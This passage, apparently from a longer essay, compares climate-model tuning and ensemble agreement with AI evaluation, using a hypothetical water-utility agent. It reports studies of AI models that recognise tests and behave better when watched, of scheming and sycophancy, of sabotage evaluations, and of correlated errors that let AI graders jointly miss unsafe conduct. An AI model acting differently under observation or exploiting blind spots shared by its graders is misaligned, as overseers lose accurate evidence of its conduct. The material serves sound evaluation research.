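In the corrected version, L had halved, which gave a sensitivity of 7°C. The most effective remedy was to make small clouds mix more with the surrounding air, which left more moisture at the heights where new cloud could form. Other adjustments had side effects, such as overly thin sea ice or too little rain on tropical land. The final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C, and the average of 100 simulations matched the observed warming very well.

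The UK Met Office's Hadley Centre did not tune its climate models to the historical record for CMIP6, the previous round of the intercomparison project. *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period* (Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) adds that the center did change the models to ensure that the total present-day forcing was positive. It therefore didn't ignore the past entirely, since a negative forcing would have cooled the simulated world. In 2020 the Met Office and its partners agreed that the simulation of the historical record was one of their models' main errors, and they set up a group to improve it.

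Some climate modeling centers make limited use of the historical record. A French center didn't use historical simulations to develop its CMIP6 model, but it chose one of its first dozen or so historical runs partly by how well the run matched a few observations. In a survey of 23 centers that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35% called 20th-century warming an important target and 30% said they didn't consider it at all.

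Tuning also doesn't guarantee that a model will match observations. According to RealClimate, CMIP5 simulations of 20th-century warming ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, which is far too wide a range for the models to have been precisely tuned to the observed warming. Half of the CMIP6 models failed Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues' test of global average temperature, even though the test allowed for natural variability and errors in the observations.

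RealClimate accepts that the Hamburg team had good reason to avoid a sensitivity of 7°C but objects to tuning toward a specific value within the plausible range. Mauritsen and Roeckner answer this kind of concern by saying that their target was the warming record and that they lowered the sensitivity only to match it. This describes their aim fairly, but it also means that neither the model's match to the record nor its sensitivity of 2.8°C is an independent finding.

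### Why different climate models match the same past

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, noticed that climate models agreed with past warming better than anyone should expect, given how uncertain their ingredients were. A simple energy budget shows how this can happen:

heat entering the ocean = forcing − L × warming

Knutti's central figures are 0.7 watts per square meter entering the ocean and 0.7°C of warming. With a forcing of 1.8 watts, the climate models' average, L is about 1.57 and the climate sensitivity is 3.7 ÷ 1.57, or 2.4°C. If aerosols cool the planet by another 0.5 watts, the forcing is 1.3, L is about 0.86 and the sensitivity is 4.3°C. Both combinations match the same past warming and ocean heat uptake, but the second implies much more warming once greenhouse gases dominate.

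Across the models in CMIP3, an earlier round of the project, the correlation between sensitivity and forcing was about −0.5, which reflects the trade-off with aerosols that Lloyd describes. Knutti thought this was unlikely to be chance, because knowing about past warming can influence modelers' choice of formulas and forcing data, consciously or not. Only seven of the 23 models included even the first of two ways aerosols alter clouds, so some of the models' agreement with past warming may have been spurious.

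The correlation narrowed the range of simulated temperatures by only about 20%, and removing it would not have changed the long-term range much. Knutti did not conclude that the projections were useless, but advised treating past warming as a constraint that rules out some combinations of settings and no longer presenting the match as an independent check.

The timing of the warming can rule out more combinations than the total can. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer calculation to estimate what would have happened if they had kept the sensitivity of 7°C and increased the aerosol cooling instead. The total warming was about right, but the simulated world was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. So a record that everyone has seen can still be evidence against some ways of matching it.

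### Can the same data tune and confirm?

Many climate scientists hold that a match with data used for tuning provides little or no support for a climate model. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this does not hold in general. They use the Bayesian account of evidence, in which data favor one hypothesis over another if the data are more probable under the first.

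Suppose two rival climate models, A and B, each have one uncertain setting with four possible values, equally plausible beforehand. The table gives an invented probability of the observed warming record under each value.

| Value of the setting | Climate model A | Climate model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.10 |

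Tuning to the record sets both models to value 2, which fits best in each. For A, the probability that value 2 is the right one rises from 25% to 50% (0.40 ÷ 0.80). The tuned models fit the record equally well, but B fits well only at that value. Averaged across its possible values, A therefore made the record twice as probable as B did, so the record favors A by two to one. Someone who began with even odds should now give A a probability of two-thirds.

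The result also depends on how plausible a setting is. If cloud measurements had already reduced the probability of value 2 in B to 5%, B's average would be 0.02 and the record would favor A by ten to one. Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in published research. One study used the same temperature records to estimate the cooling from aerosols and to conclude that simulations with both human and natural influences on climate were better than simulations with only human ones.

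If a scientist has already raised a probability to two-thirds because of the warming record, doubling the odds again would wrongly count the record twice. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring at the crime scene, and then treats the earring as further evidence against her.

### The case for held-out data

The calculation requires the whole table, which outsiders rarely have. If each team publishes only its tuned version, outsiders see 0.40 for both and can't tell that B was harder to fit. Even the teams may not know, because running a large climate model with every combination of settings would take too much computing time. Mauritsen and Roeckner also say that the line between tuning and other decisions about a model's design isn't always clear.

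Held-out data are observations that nobody used to build or tune the model. Suppose the tuned version of model A gives such observations a probability of 0.30 and the tuned version of model B gives them 0.10. The observations then favor the tuned A over the tuned B by three to one, and an outsider can calculate this ratio without knowing which settings either team rejected.

Held-out data also help expose a setting that compensates for an error elsewhere in the model. Steele and Werndl suggest that many climate scientists distrust tuning because a formula chosen to improve the fit can hide such an error. The formula may then fail on new data. The philosopher Mathias Frisch accepts that tuning is unavoidable, but argues that under some conditions a successful prediction confirms a climate model more than a fit to known data does (Frisch 2014, *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning*).

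Steele and Werndl later conceded, in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), that cross-validation supports part of the case for separate data. In cross-validation, a scientist fits a model to some of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts left out. This is harder to do honestly with the warming record, which every climate modeler already knows.

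Steele and Werndl seem right that tuning data can be evidence, and that how easily a model fits the data is part of that evidence. Their opponents also seem right to give little credit to a match when nobody can say how many alternatives the team tried. The Hamburg team's match with total warming is an example, since the team intended to keep adjusting its model until it matched.

But held-out data from the past can't solve the problem of extrapolation. If past and future climates are unrelated in the relevant respect, past data give no reason to prefer one model over another, and holding some of the data out doesn't help. Comparing two models also can't rule out a better one that nobody has thought of. One model may be twice as well supported as the other while an unknown third is far better than both.

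The same reasoning applies to the utility. Suppose its engineer adjusts how quickly simulated operators answer until the evaluation reproduces the number of low-pressure breaches in June and July. The match is some evidence for the rest of the simulator if almost any realistic answer time would have produced it, but much weaker evidence if only an answer time of exactly 11 minutes would have. The engineer can then freeze the settings and check them against the August breaches, which is a better test, though still not a test of a record drought.

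### When an AI model has seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether AI models could fix software. It consists of 500 real problems from public code projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

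OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train AI models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

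The other reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier AI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description.

These two faults make each other worse. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so an AI model that had never seen the answers would have had trouble scoring much above 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, an AI model can gain most easily by remembering details that nobody could work out from the problem description. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software and used them to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required.

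A new test doesn't necessarily solve both problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and an AI model passes 80.3% of them, then at least 10% of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Some of these probably have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

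### Teaching the test instead of the conduct

SWE-bench measures ability, and an AI model that has memorized the answers can look more able than it is. Conduct is harder to test, because training on scenarios like those in the test is also a sensible way to improve conduct. None of the work on climate tuning addresses this problem, so the following argument is an inference from how training works.

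Suppose the developer trains the agent on 500 drought drills and rewards it for leaving the reserve alone until an operator approves. At least two habits would earn full reward:

- Wait for approval whenever a decision concerns the reserve.
- Wait for approval whenever the situation looks like one of the drills.

Every training case was a drill, so the training results can't show which of the two habits the AI learned. A new drill in the same style can't show this either, even if the developer never trained on it. A pass is equally likely under both habits, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The evaluator needs cases where the two habits lead to different actions, such as a decision about the reserve in the middle of a long, untidy log of real operator messages.

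Developers can still use such training. If they vary the drills enough, the general habit may well be the easier one to learn. But they should keep some kinds of scenario out of training, and the evaluator should ask which ones. Passing a few held-back drills is much weaker evidence if the agent has practiced others of the same kind.

### How often AI models recognize a test

The comparison with climate science fails most seriously on evaluation awareness, because the atmosphere doesn't react to being studied. If an AI system does, running more tests won't correct for it.

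Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, it will break the rule in 0.02% of test cases and 1.9% of real ones. The test would then understate the real rate by a factor of 95.

Besides forecasting misconduct after release, Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of transcripts from GPT-5.2: real conversations, simulated ones in which the model answered its earlier conversations again, and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of its conduct) and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would oversee or judge its work.

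| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.20–26.80% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Ability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the AI model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

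The simulated rates are close to the real ones, which removes one likely reason for the agent to behave differently in simulation and in reality. Traditional tests can't do this. But the match doesn't show that the agent behaves the same way in both.

An AI model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered during the task whether it was being tested. It may also respond to a clue without mentioning it in its reasoning. Equal averages can hide differences in which conversations arouse suspicion, and it would matter a great deal if the 5% included most of the risky ones. Behavior can also differ for reasons unrelated to awareness of testing. For example, a mismatch in the test environment caused most of the calculator hacking error.

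A test can still be useful even when awareness of testing is high, because an agent that follows the rules whether or not it suspects a test will give an accurate result. The evaluator has to find out whether suspicion changes what the agent does.

### What one sentence about testing can change

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 AI models from 13 developers play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios set each of five factors to low or high (the chance of success, support at home, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost), which gave 32 combinations. Each AI model rated every combination ten times in its plain form and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

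The sentence lowered the average rating for willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. The ratings of all 20 AI models fell, by between 5 and 27 points.

Adding the sentence also changed which facts most affected the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 AI models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it. The main change was that the chance of success and support at home counted for less. The weight on civilian casualties barely changed relative to the spread of the ratings, so the shift isn't good evidence that the AI models had begun to care more about civilians.

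An evaluator therefore couldn't correct for the sentence by adding 13 points to every rating. The correction would depend on the AI model and the facts of the case, and nobody would have worked one out for the facts of an unprecedented drought.

Chupilkin says that the results don't establish deception. They may not even mainly reflect the mention of a test, because a sentence that mentions human values could act as an instruction to follow them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A third condition, such as a request to follow human values with no mention of a test, would have helped separate them. The task was also artificial, since the AI models could respond only with a number.

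Why an AI model behaves differently during tests matters for projecting its behavior in deployment. Researchers often worry about scheming, in which an AI model hides its aims from the people testing it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that some AI models are instead giving researchers what they seem to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. Training AI models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart using their methods for examining a model's internal activity.

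The two explanations imply different risks for the utility. A scheming agent would be most dangerous when it thought nobody was checking, while a sycophantic one would be most dangerous when an exhausted operator clearly wanted the hospital to have water but hadn't approved the release. Either agent might have a perfect record in drills where the simulated operator plainly wants the rules kept.

### When the situation itself looks like a test

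The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has tried to separate two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. One is something in the environment, such as an implausible tool response, and the other is the task itself (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

Researchers wanted to know whether AI models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and produced the tool responses. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers took logs of their own staff's work with a coding assistant, summarized the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. They then showed AI models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked them which was the evaluation.

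On these ordinary tasks, most AI models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the environment itself contained few clues. But when the researchers put the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, the models could tell them from real work. In their explanations, the models often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

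The study found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, and every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. When it wrote out its reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, without being asked, in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after raising the possibility, the AI models often treated the scenario as real. Still, Souly and colleagues say that this awareness complicates their results, and they expect more capable AI models to recognize such scenarios more easily. All the AI models they tested are now at least a year old.

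They suggest that test awareness caused by the task itself may be partly unavoidable. Developers probably don't yet use AI models for many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators most want to test, so an AI model has good reason to suspect that such a task isn't real. The evaluation can still be useful if the real task would arouse the same suspicion, because the AI model should then behave similarly in both.

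This matters for any unprecedented deployment. A drought worse than any on record, a hospital without water and an operator who doesn't answer look like something an evaluator made up, so the agent might well mistake the real emergency for a drill. The utility therefore needs drills that arouse about as much suspicion as the real drought would, rather than none, but nobody can measure how much that is until the drought comes.

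A difference seems likely because a real drought would build up over months of falling reservoir levels and worried messages, all of which the agent could read, while a drill might begin on the worst day. The engineer could reduce the difference by starting each drill from a long, realistic log.

The engineer could also measure how much suspecting a test changes the agent's behavior by running 1,000 drill days with a notice that this is a test and another 1,000 without it. If the agent breaks a rule on about 12 days in each set, awareness is a smaller worry. If it breaks a rule on two days with the notice and 20 without, even 20 may be too low an estimate of how often it breaks rules when it doesn't suspect a test, because it may have suspected one on many of the days without the notice.

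Telling the agent that the drought is real is unlikely to convince it. Baek and colleagues told AI models that they were in real use, and the models still classified 15% to 55% of the interactions as evaluations. The models were right, since the researchers had written the material for an experiment. But an agent that has seen the same claim in many tests has little reason to believe an operator who makes it during a real drought.

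## What agreement among models or graders shows

An evaluator who doesn't trust any single test can use several and see whether they agree. Suppose the water utility has AI models from three companies grade the log of a drought drill, and all three label the agent's conduct safe. Their agreement seems more convincing than one grader's label. Climate scientists often have more confidence in a result when climate models agree on it, but philosophers dispute how much confidence that agreement justifies.

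Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, treats the members of an ensemble as agreeing on a hypothesis if each member's result entails it, even if the results differ. For example, if every simulation shows between 1.2 and 1.4°C of warming, they all agree that warming will be between 1 and 1.5°C.

### What agreement would have to show

Parker considers what follows when climate models agree on a hypothesis about the future climate that scientists want to investigate and don't already think very likely or very unlikely. Agreement might show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. She argues that scientists can't show that today's climate models meet the conditions for agreement to do any of these things.

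When all the models in an ensemble agree on a hypothesis, it is likely to be true if the ensemble very probably includes at least one model that is right about it. Scientists can't establish this from how the models were chosen, because the usual ensembles contain whatever research centers happened to build, not a thorough sample from a range wide enough to include a good model. Nobody knows how far the range of plausible climate models extends. A record of past ensembles usually including a correct model would support the assumption, but scientists have little such evidence for changes over many decades, and tuning makes success on past data less impressive.

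Agreement among models justifies much more confidence in a hypothesis if the models are much more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. But climate models all leave out certain processes and often simplify others in the same way, so they might agree even if they are wrong. Parker claims only that the value of agreement as evidence is largely unknown, not that agreement counts against a hypothesis.

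She reaches the same result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they vote independently and each is right more often than wrong. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they always vote alike, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

The idea of security comes from the philosopher Kent Staley. Evidence is more secure if it would still support the hypothesis after one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Suppose an AI grader reads the utility's log and finds no release from the firefighting reserve, and a flow meter also shows none. If the grader misread the log, the meter reading is still evidence that there was no release. The second source adds security because the two rest on different assumptions and each is good evidence on its own. But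 climate models share many assumptions, and scientists often can't say how strong a single model's result is as evidence about the distant future.

Parker calls her findings "disappointing", but they don't cast doubt on global warming, because the evidence for it goes beyond agreement among large climate models.

### Agreement with other support

Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, argues that agreement among models can support a hypothesis when combined with other evidence. She considers climate models that share a "causal core", such as the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but differ in other parts, such as their cloud formulas. Scientists have separate evidence for the parts that differ. If the models also reproduce observations, all this evidence together supports the shared cause. Her example is 58 simulations from 14 climate models,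 all of which included greenhouse gases and produced the warming of the late 20th century. Because the models vary, it is less likely that one particular cloud formula was responsible for the result.

This is compatible with most of Parker's claims. Lloyd is mainly concerned with what caused past warming, and people can understand a cause well without being able to predict its effects. She points out that exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles but poorly predicts who will fall ill. She also accepts that many climate models are variants of others. They therefore differ from the 13 separate methods that the physicist Jean Perrin used to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance.

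The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin has also defended reasoning from robustness when scientists compare climate models. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, knows of no one else who disputes the view that agreement can't confirm hypotheses about the future, but adds that O'Loughlin, like Lloyd, uses "robustness" to mean something very different from agreement. O'Loughlin has also written about using such comparisons to diagnose errors. They can help with this even when the results conflict. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found the fault in CESM2 by swapping its cloud formulas for older ones and seeing which change mattered.

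### Three graders that share mistakes

Dethier thinks the debate has exaggerated the need for independence, and uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold to show why. Let E be a set of results and e any one of them. The set favors hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ by this ratio:

P(E|H₁) ÷ P(E|H₂) = [S(E,H₁) ÷ S(E,H₂)] × the product of every P(e|H₁) ÷ P(e|H₂)

The product combines the support that each result gives separately. S measures similarity, meaning how much more probable the results are together than they would be if they were independent:

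S(E,H) = P(E|H) ÷ the product of every P(e|H)

If the results are independent under a hypothesis, S is 1.

Suppose each of the utility's three graders has a 0.9 probability of labeling safe conduct as safe and a 0.3 probability of labeling unsafe conduct as safe. The table compares independent graders with graders that tend to make the same mistakes.

| | If the conduct is safe | If it is unsafe | Ratio |
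|---|---|---|---|
| One grader labels it safe | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| All three do, independently | 0.729 | 0.027 | 27 |
| All three do, with shared mistakes | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
| Similarity (S) with shared mistakes | 1.17 | 7.41 | 0.157 |

An evaluator who starts with even odds that the conduct is safe should end up 96% sure that it is if the graders are independent (27 ÷ 28). If they share mistakes, the similarity terms reduce the likelihood ratio from 27 to 4.25 (27 × 0.157), and the evaluator should be only 81% sure, compared with 75% from one grader alone.

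Most of the loss comes from cases where the conduct is unsafe. The chance that all three graders miss unsafe conduct rises from 2.7% to 20%, while the chance that all three correctly identify safe conduct rises only from about 73% to 85%.

Agreement among graders can even be evidence against the label they agree on. Suppose three weaker graders each label safe conduct safe 60% of the time and unsafe conduct safe 30% of the time, so a single "safe" label is twice as likely when the conduct is safe. If their false alarms fall mostly on different logs, all three might label safe conduct safe only 10% of the time. If they also miss mostly the same breaches, all three might label unsafe conduct safe 25% of the time. Three "safe" labels would then be 2.5 times as likely when the conduct is unsafe.

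Dethier accepts that this can happen but thinks scientists would have noticed if climate models were that misleading. Unless they are, even similar models can together provide strong evidence. In Dethier's example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would favor the hypothesis by about 58 to one. Even if similarity reduced this ratio by a factor of five, it would still be about 12 to one, enough to take someone from even odds to more than 90% confidence.

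Dethier considers these assumptions pessimistic, if anything, but the result depends heavily on the factor of five. If the ten were near-copies of one climate model, the ratio would be only about 1.5. The simulations of the tropical Pacific show that nearly all the models in a large ensemble can share the same error. Scientists did notice, as Dethier would expect, but only after decades of observations. They have no observations of the climate of 2100 to compare with the models.

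### Which questions agreement can answer

Dethier agrees with Parker that agreement is of little use in most current climate research, but thinks this is mainly because of the questions scientists ask. The question "Is climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C?" has two answers that exclude each other, so agreement can favor one over the other. The question "Which range is it in?" has answers that overlap. If every climate model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every value is also between 1 and 5°C, and between −100 and 100°C. The models agree on all three ranges, which gives no reason to prefer the narrowest.

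Perrin avoided this problem because he knew roughly how large each method's error could be, so he could look for the range of values that all his results allowed. Climate scientists don't know the likely errors of their models well enough to do the same.

Using climate models and other kinds of evidence, the IPCC's 2013 report concluded that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The models it assessed gave values from 2.1 to 4.7°C, so their range didn't match the one the IPCC chose. Choosing between ranges requires looking at how the results are distributed, which a simple report of agreement leaves out.

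The utility has both kinds of question. Suppose three differently built simulators estimate the agent's breach rate at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.4% of drought days. They agree that it is below 1%, the rate at which the utility would fail an agent. They also agree that it is below 0.5% and below 5%, so the city can't tell from their agreement which rate to plan for.

Dethier's argument about overlapping ranges seems right, and it would hold even if the members of an ensemble were fully independent. But it doesn't resolve Parker's concern about yes-or-no questions, because the strength of the evidence still depends on how often the members would be wrong together. Climate scientists can't measure this for projections of the distant future, but AI evaluators can at least measure it for graders by testing them on cases where the right label is known.

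### How alike AI models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 AI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

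Kim and colleagues also graded AI models using another model's answers as the answer key. Each answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key's own mistakes counted as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

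Two AI models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because their agreement is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer.

The researchers had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 AI models, with no answer key. The models had also taken a multiple-choice version of the test, which measured their actual accuracy. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice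 version and Llama scored 51%. The utility therefore has some reason to avoid graders that resemble the AI model inside its agent, even graders made by another company.

Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 AI models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. All these systems are now old, but later work on graders has found the same general problem.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families. In the main experiment, the judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely above the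 best single judge's 71.8%.

Kohli summarizes such results with an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, then:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent.

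*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the closest published match to the utility's three graders. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies. On 400 pairs of replies from a general benchmark, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their three verdicts provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71%, and the equivalent number of independent judges was again about 1.4.

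Asking several AI models to forecast an outcome may be little better than asking one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

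The effective number of independent graders can also mislead, because it depends only on correlations between pairs. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of breaches, and each pair misses 4% together, as it would if their errors were independent. The error correlations are zero, so the effective number is three. But the third grader might still miss every breach that the other two both miss. All three would then miss 4% of breaches together, five times the 0.8% that full independence implies.

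In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 AI models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. But the study directly measures how often an ensemble has no correct member, which Parker's first condition depends on.

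### Hard questions and shared origins

AI models might get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyzes data from the same two leaderboards and finds that much of the apparent similarity between models disappears or reverses once the analysis accounts for each question's difficulty. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own finding that all 32 of its judges were wrong on the same 38 items in one dataset.

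Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people had given each pair of sentences. The draws were independent for each pair, but the ten simulated people were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, because some pairs misled many people. The AI judges did worse, so difficult pairs probably don't fully explain their correlated errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the mistakes of smaller AI models, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the general benchmark.

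The objection matters for explaining why AI models are alike, but it matters less to an evaluator interpreting three "safe" labels. If all three graders miss 20% of breaches, the ratio is 4.25 whether the cause is similar training or breaches that are hard to see. The cause matters more when the evaluator tries to improve the panel, because a grader with different training may not help if the log is misleading.

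Climate models resemble one another partly because research centers share code and approximate formulas. The table of heat absorption that Zhu and colleagues describe is an example. If several climate models use it, they will all have its errors in a very hot climate, so their agreement there will be weak evidence that the table is right. Scientists can reduce this problem by tracing which components each climate model uses.

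AI models can share training data, methods and basic designs, but developers keep much of this secret. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. On the larger leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same basic design and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal.

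Choosing graders from different companies therefore helps less than it might seem. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference in similarity between same-family pairs and other pairs when the models estimated quantities. But similarity can vary greatly with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of less accurate models averaged 0.90.

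Nobody has established which parts of training do most to make models' errors similar. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues trained three judge models on people's preferences between replies, and the judges' errors became slightly less correlated. The experiment was brief and the models were small, so it doesn't rule out that training makes larger models' errors more correlated.

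### What agreement can settle for the utility

Shared mistakes among the graders could change the verdict on the utility's agent. Suppose the agent breaks a rule on six of the 1,000 simulated days, and the pass mark allows four. The engineer reviews every day that at least one grader flags, and correctly dismisses the false alarms. If the graders miss breaches independently, there is a 2.7% chance that all three miss any given breach, and the agent has about a 1% chance of passing. If they tend to miss the same breaches, and that 2.7% rises to 20%, the agent has about a 34% chance of passing.

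The engineer can estimate that 20% by writing 100 logs with known breaches and counting how many all three graders miss. If no breach gets past all three, the true rate is probably below about 3%, and three labels of "safe" would favor safe conduct by at least 28 to one (0.85 ÷ 0.03). But the breaches in these logs have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A breach is easy to spot when the agent opens the reserve without asking anyone, and probably harder when a supervisor without authority gives permission.

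If the graders share mistakes, the utility may gain more from adding a different kind of grader than from adding another leading AI model. A fourth grader that labels safe conduct safe 80% of the time and unsafe conduct safe 40% of the time is worse than the other three. But if its mistakes are independent of theirs, its agreement would double the ratio from 4.25 to 8.5. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading AI models and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number on the general benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weaker graders may therefore be more useful for flagging cases than for outvoting better graders.

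Disagreement among graders is useful for choosing which logs a person should read. In Kohli's main experiment, the majority was right only 63% of the time when the judges disagreed. The engineer should also read a random sample of the unanimous cases, because a mistake that all the graders share produces no disagreement.

Agreement among graders can help settle whether the agent used the reserve without a recorded "yes" from the operator on duty, but not whether the utility chose the right definition of approval. If three AI models all classify forty minutes of silence as approval, they may have learned the same tendency from similar training data, and the people who depend on the reserve could still reasonably object.

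The graders also can't show that the drill resembles a real drought. They all read the same log, so if the simulated hospital is unrealistic or the agent recognized the test, every grader can label the log correctly and the evaluation can still be wrong about the agent. Drills in several independently built simulators would be better evidence on this point, as long as the simulators don't all rely on the same assumptions about how operators and hospitals behave when water runs short.

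## What the spread of an ensemble measures

The members of an ensemble usually aren't a fair sample of all the plausible ways to answer a question, so the spread of their results isn't a reliable measure of the uncertainty. People often treat it as one. If 25 climate models give between 2 and 4.5°C of warming by 2100, a planner may assume that the real figure will fall in that range. The utility's engineer might do the same with three simulators that give breach rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.4%.

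### A collection of whatever exists

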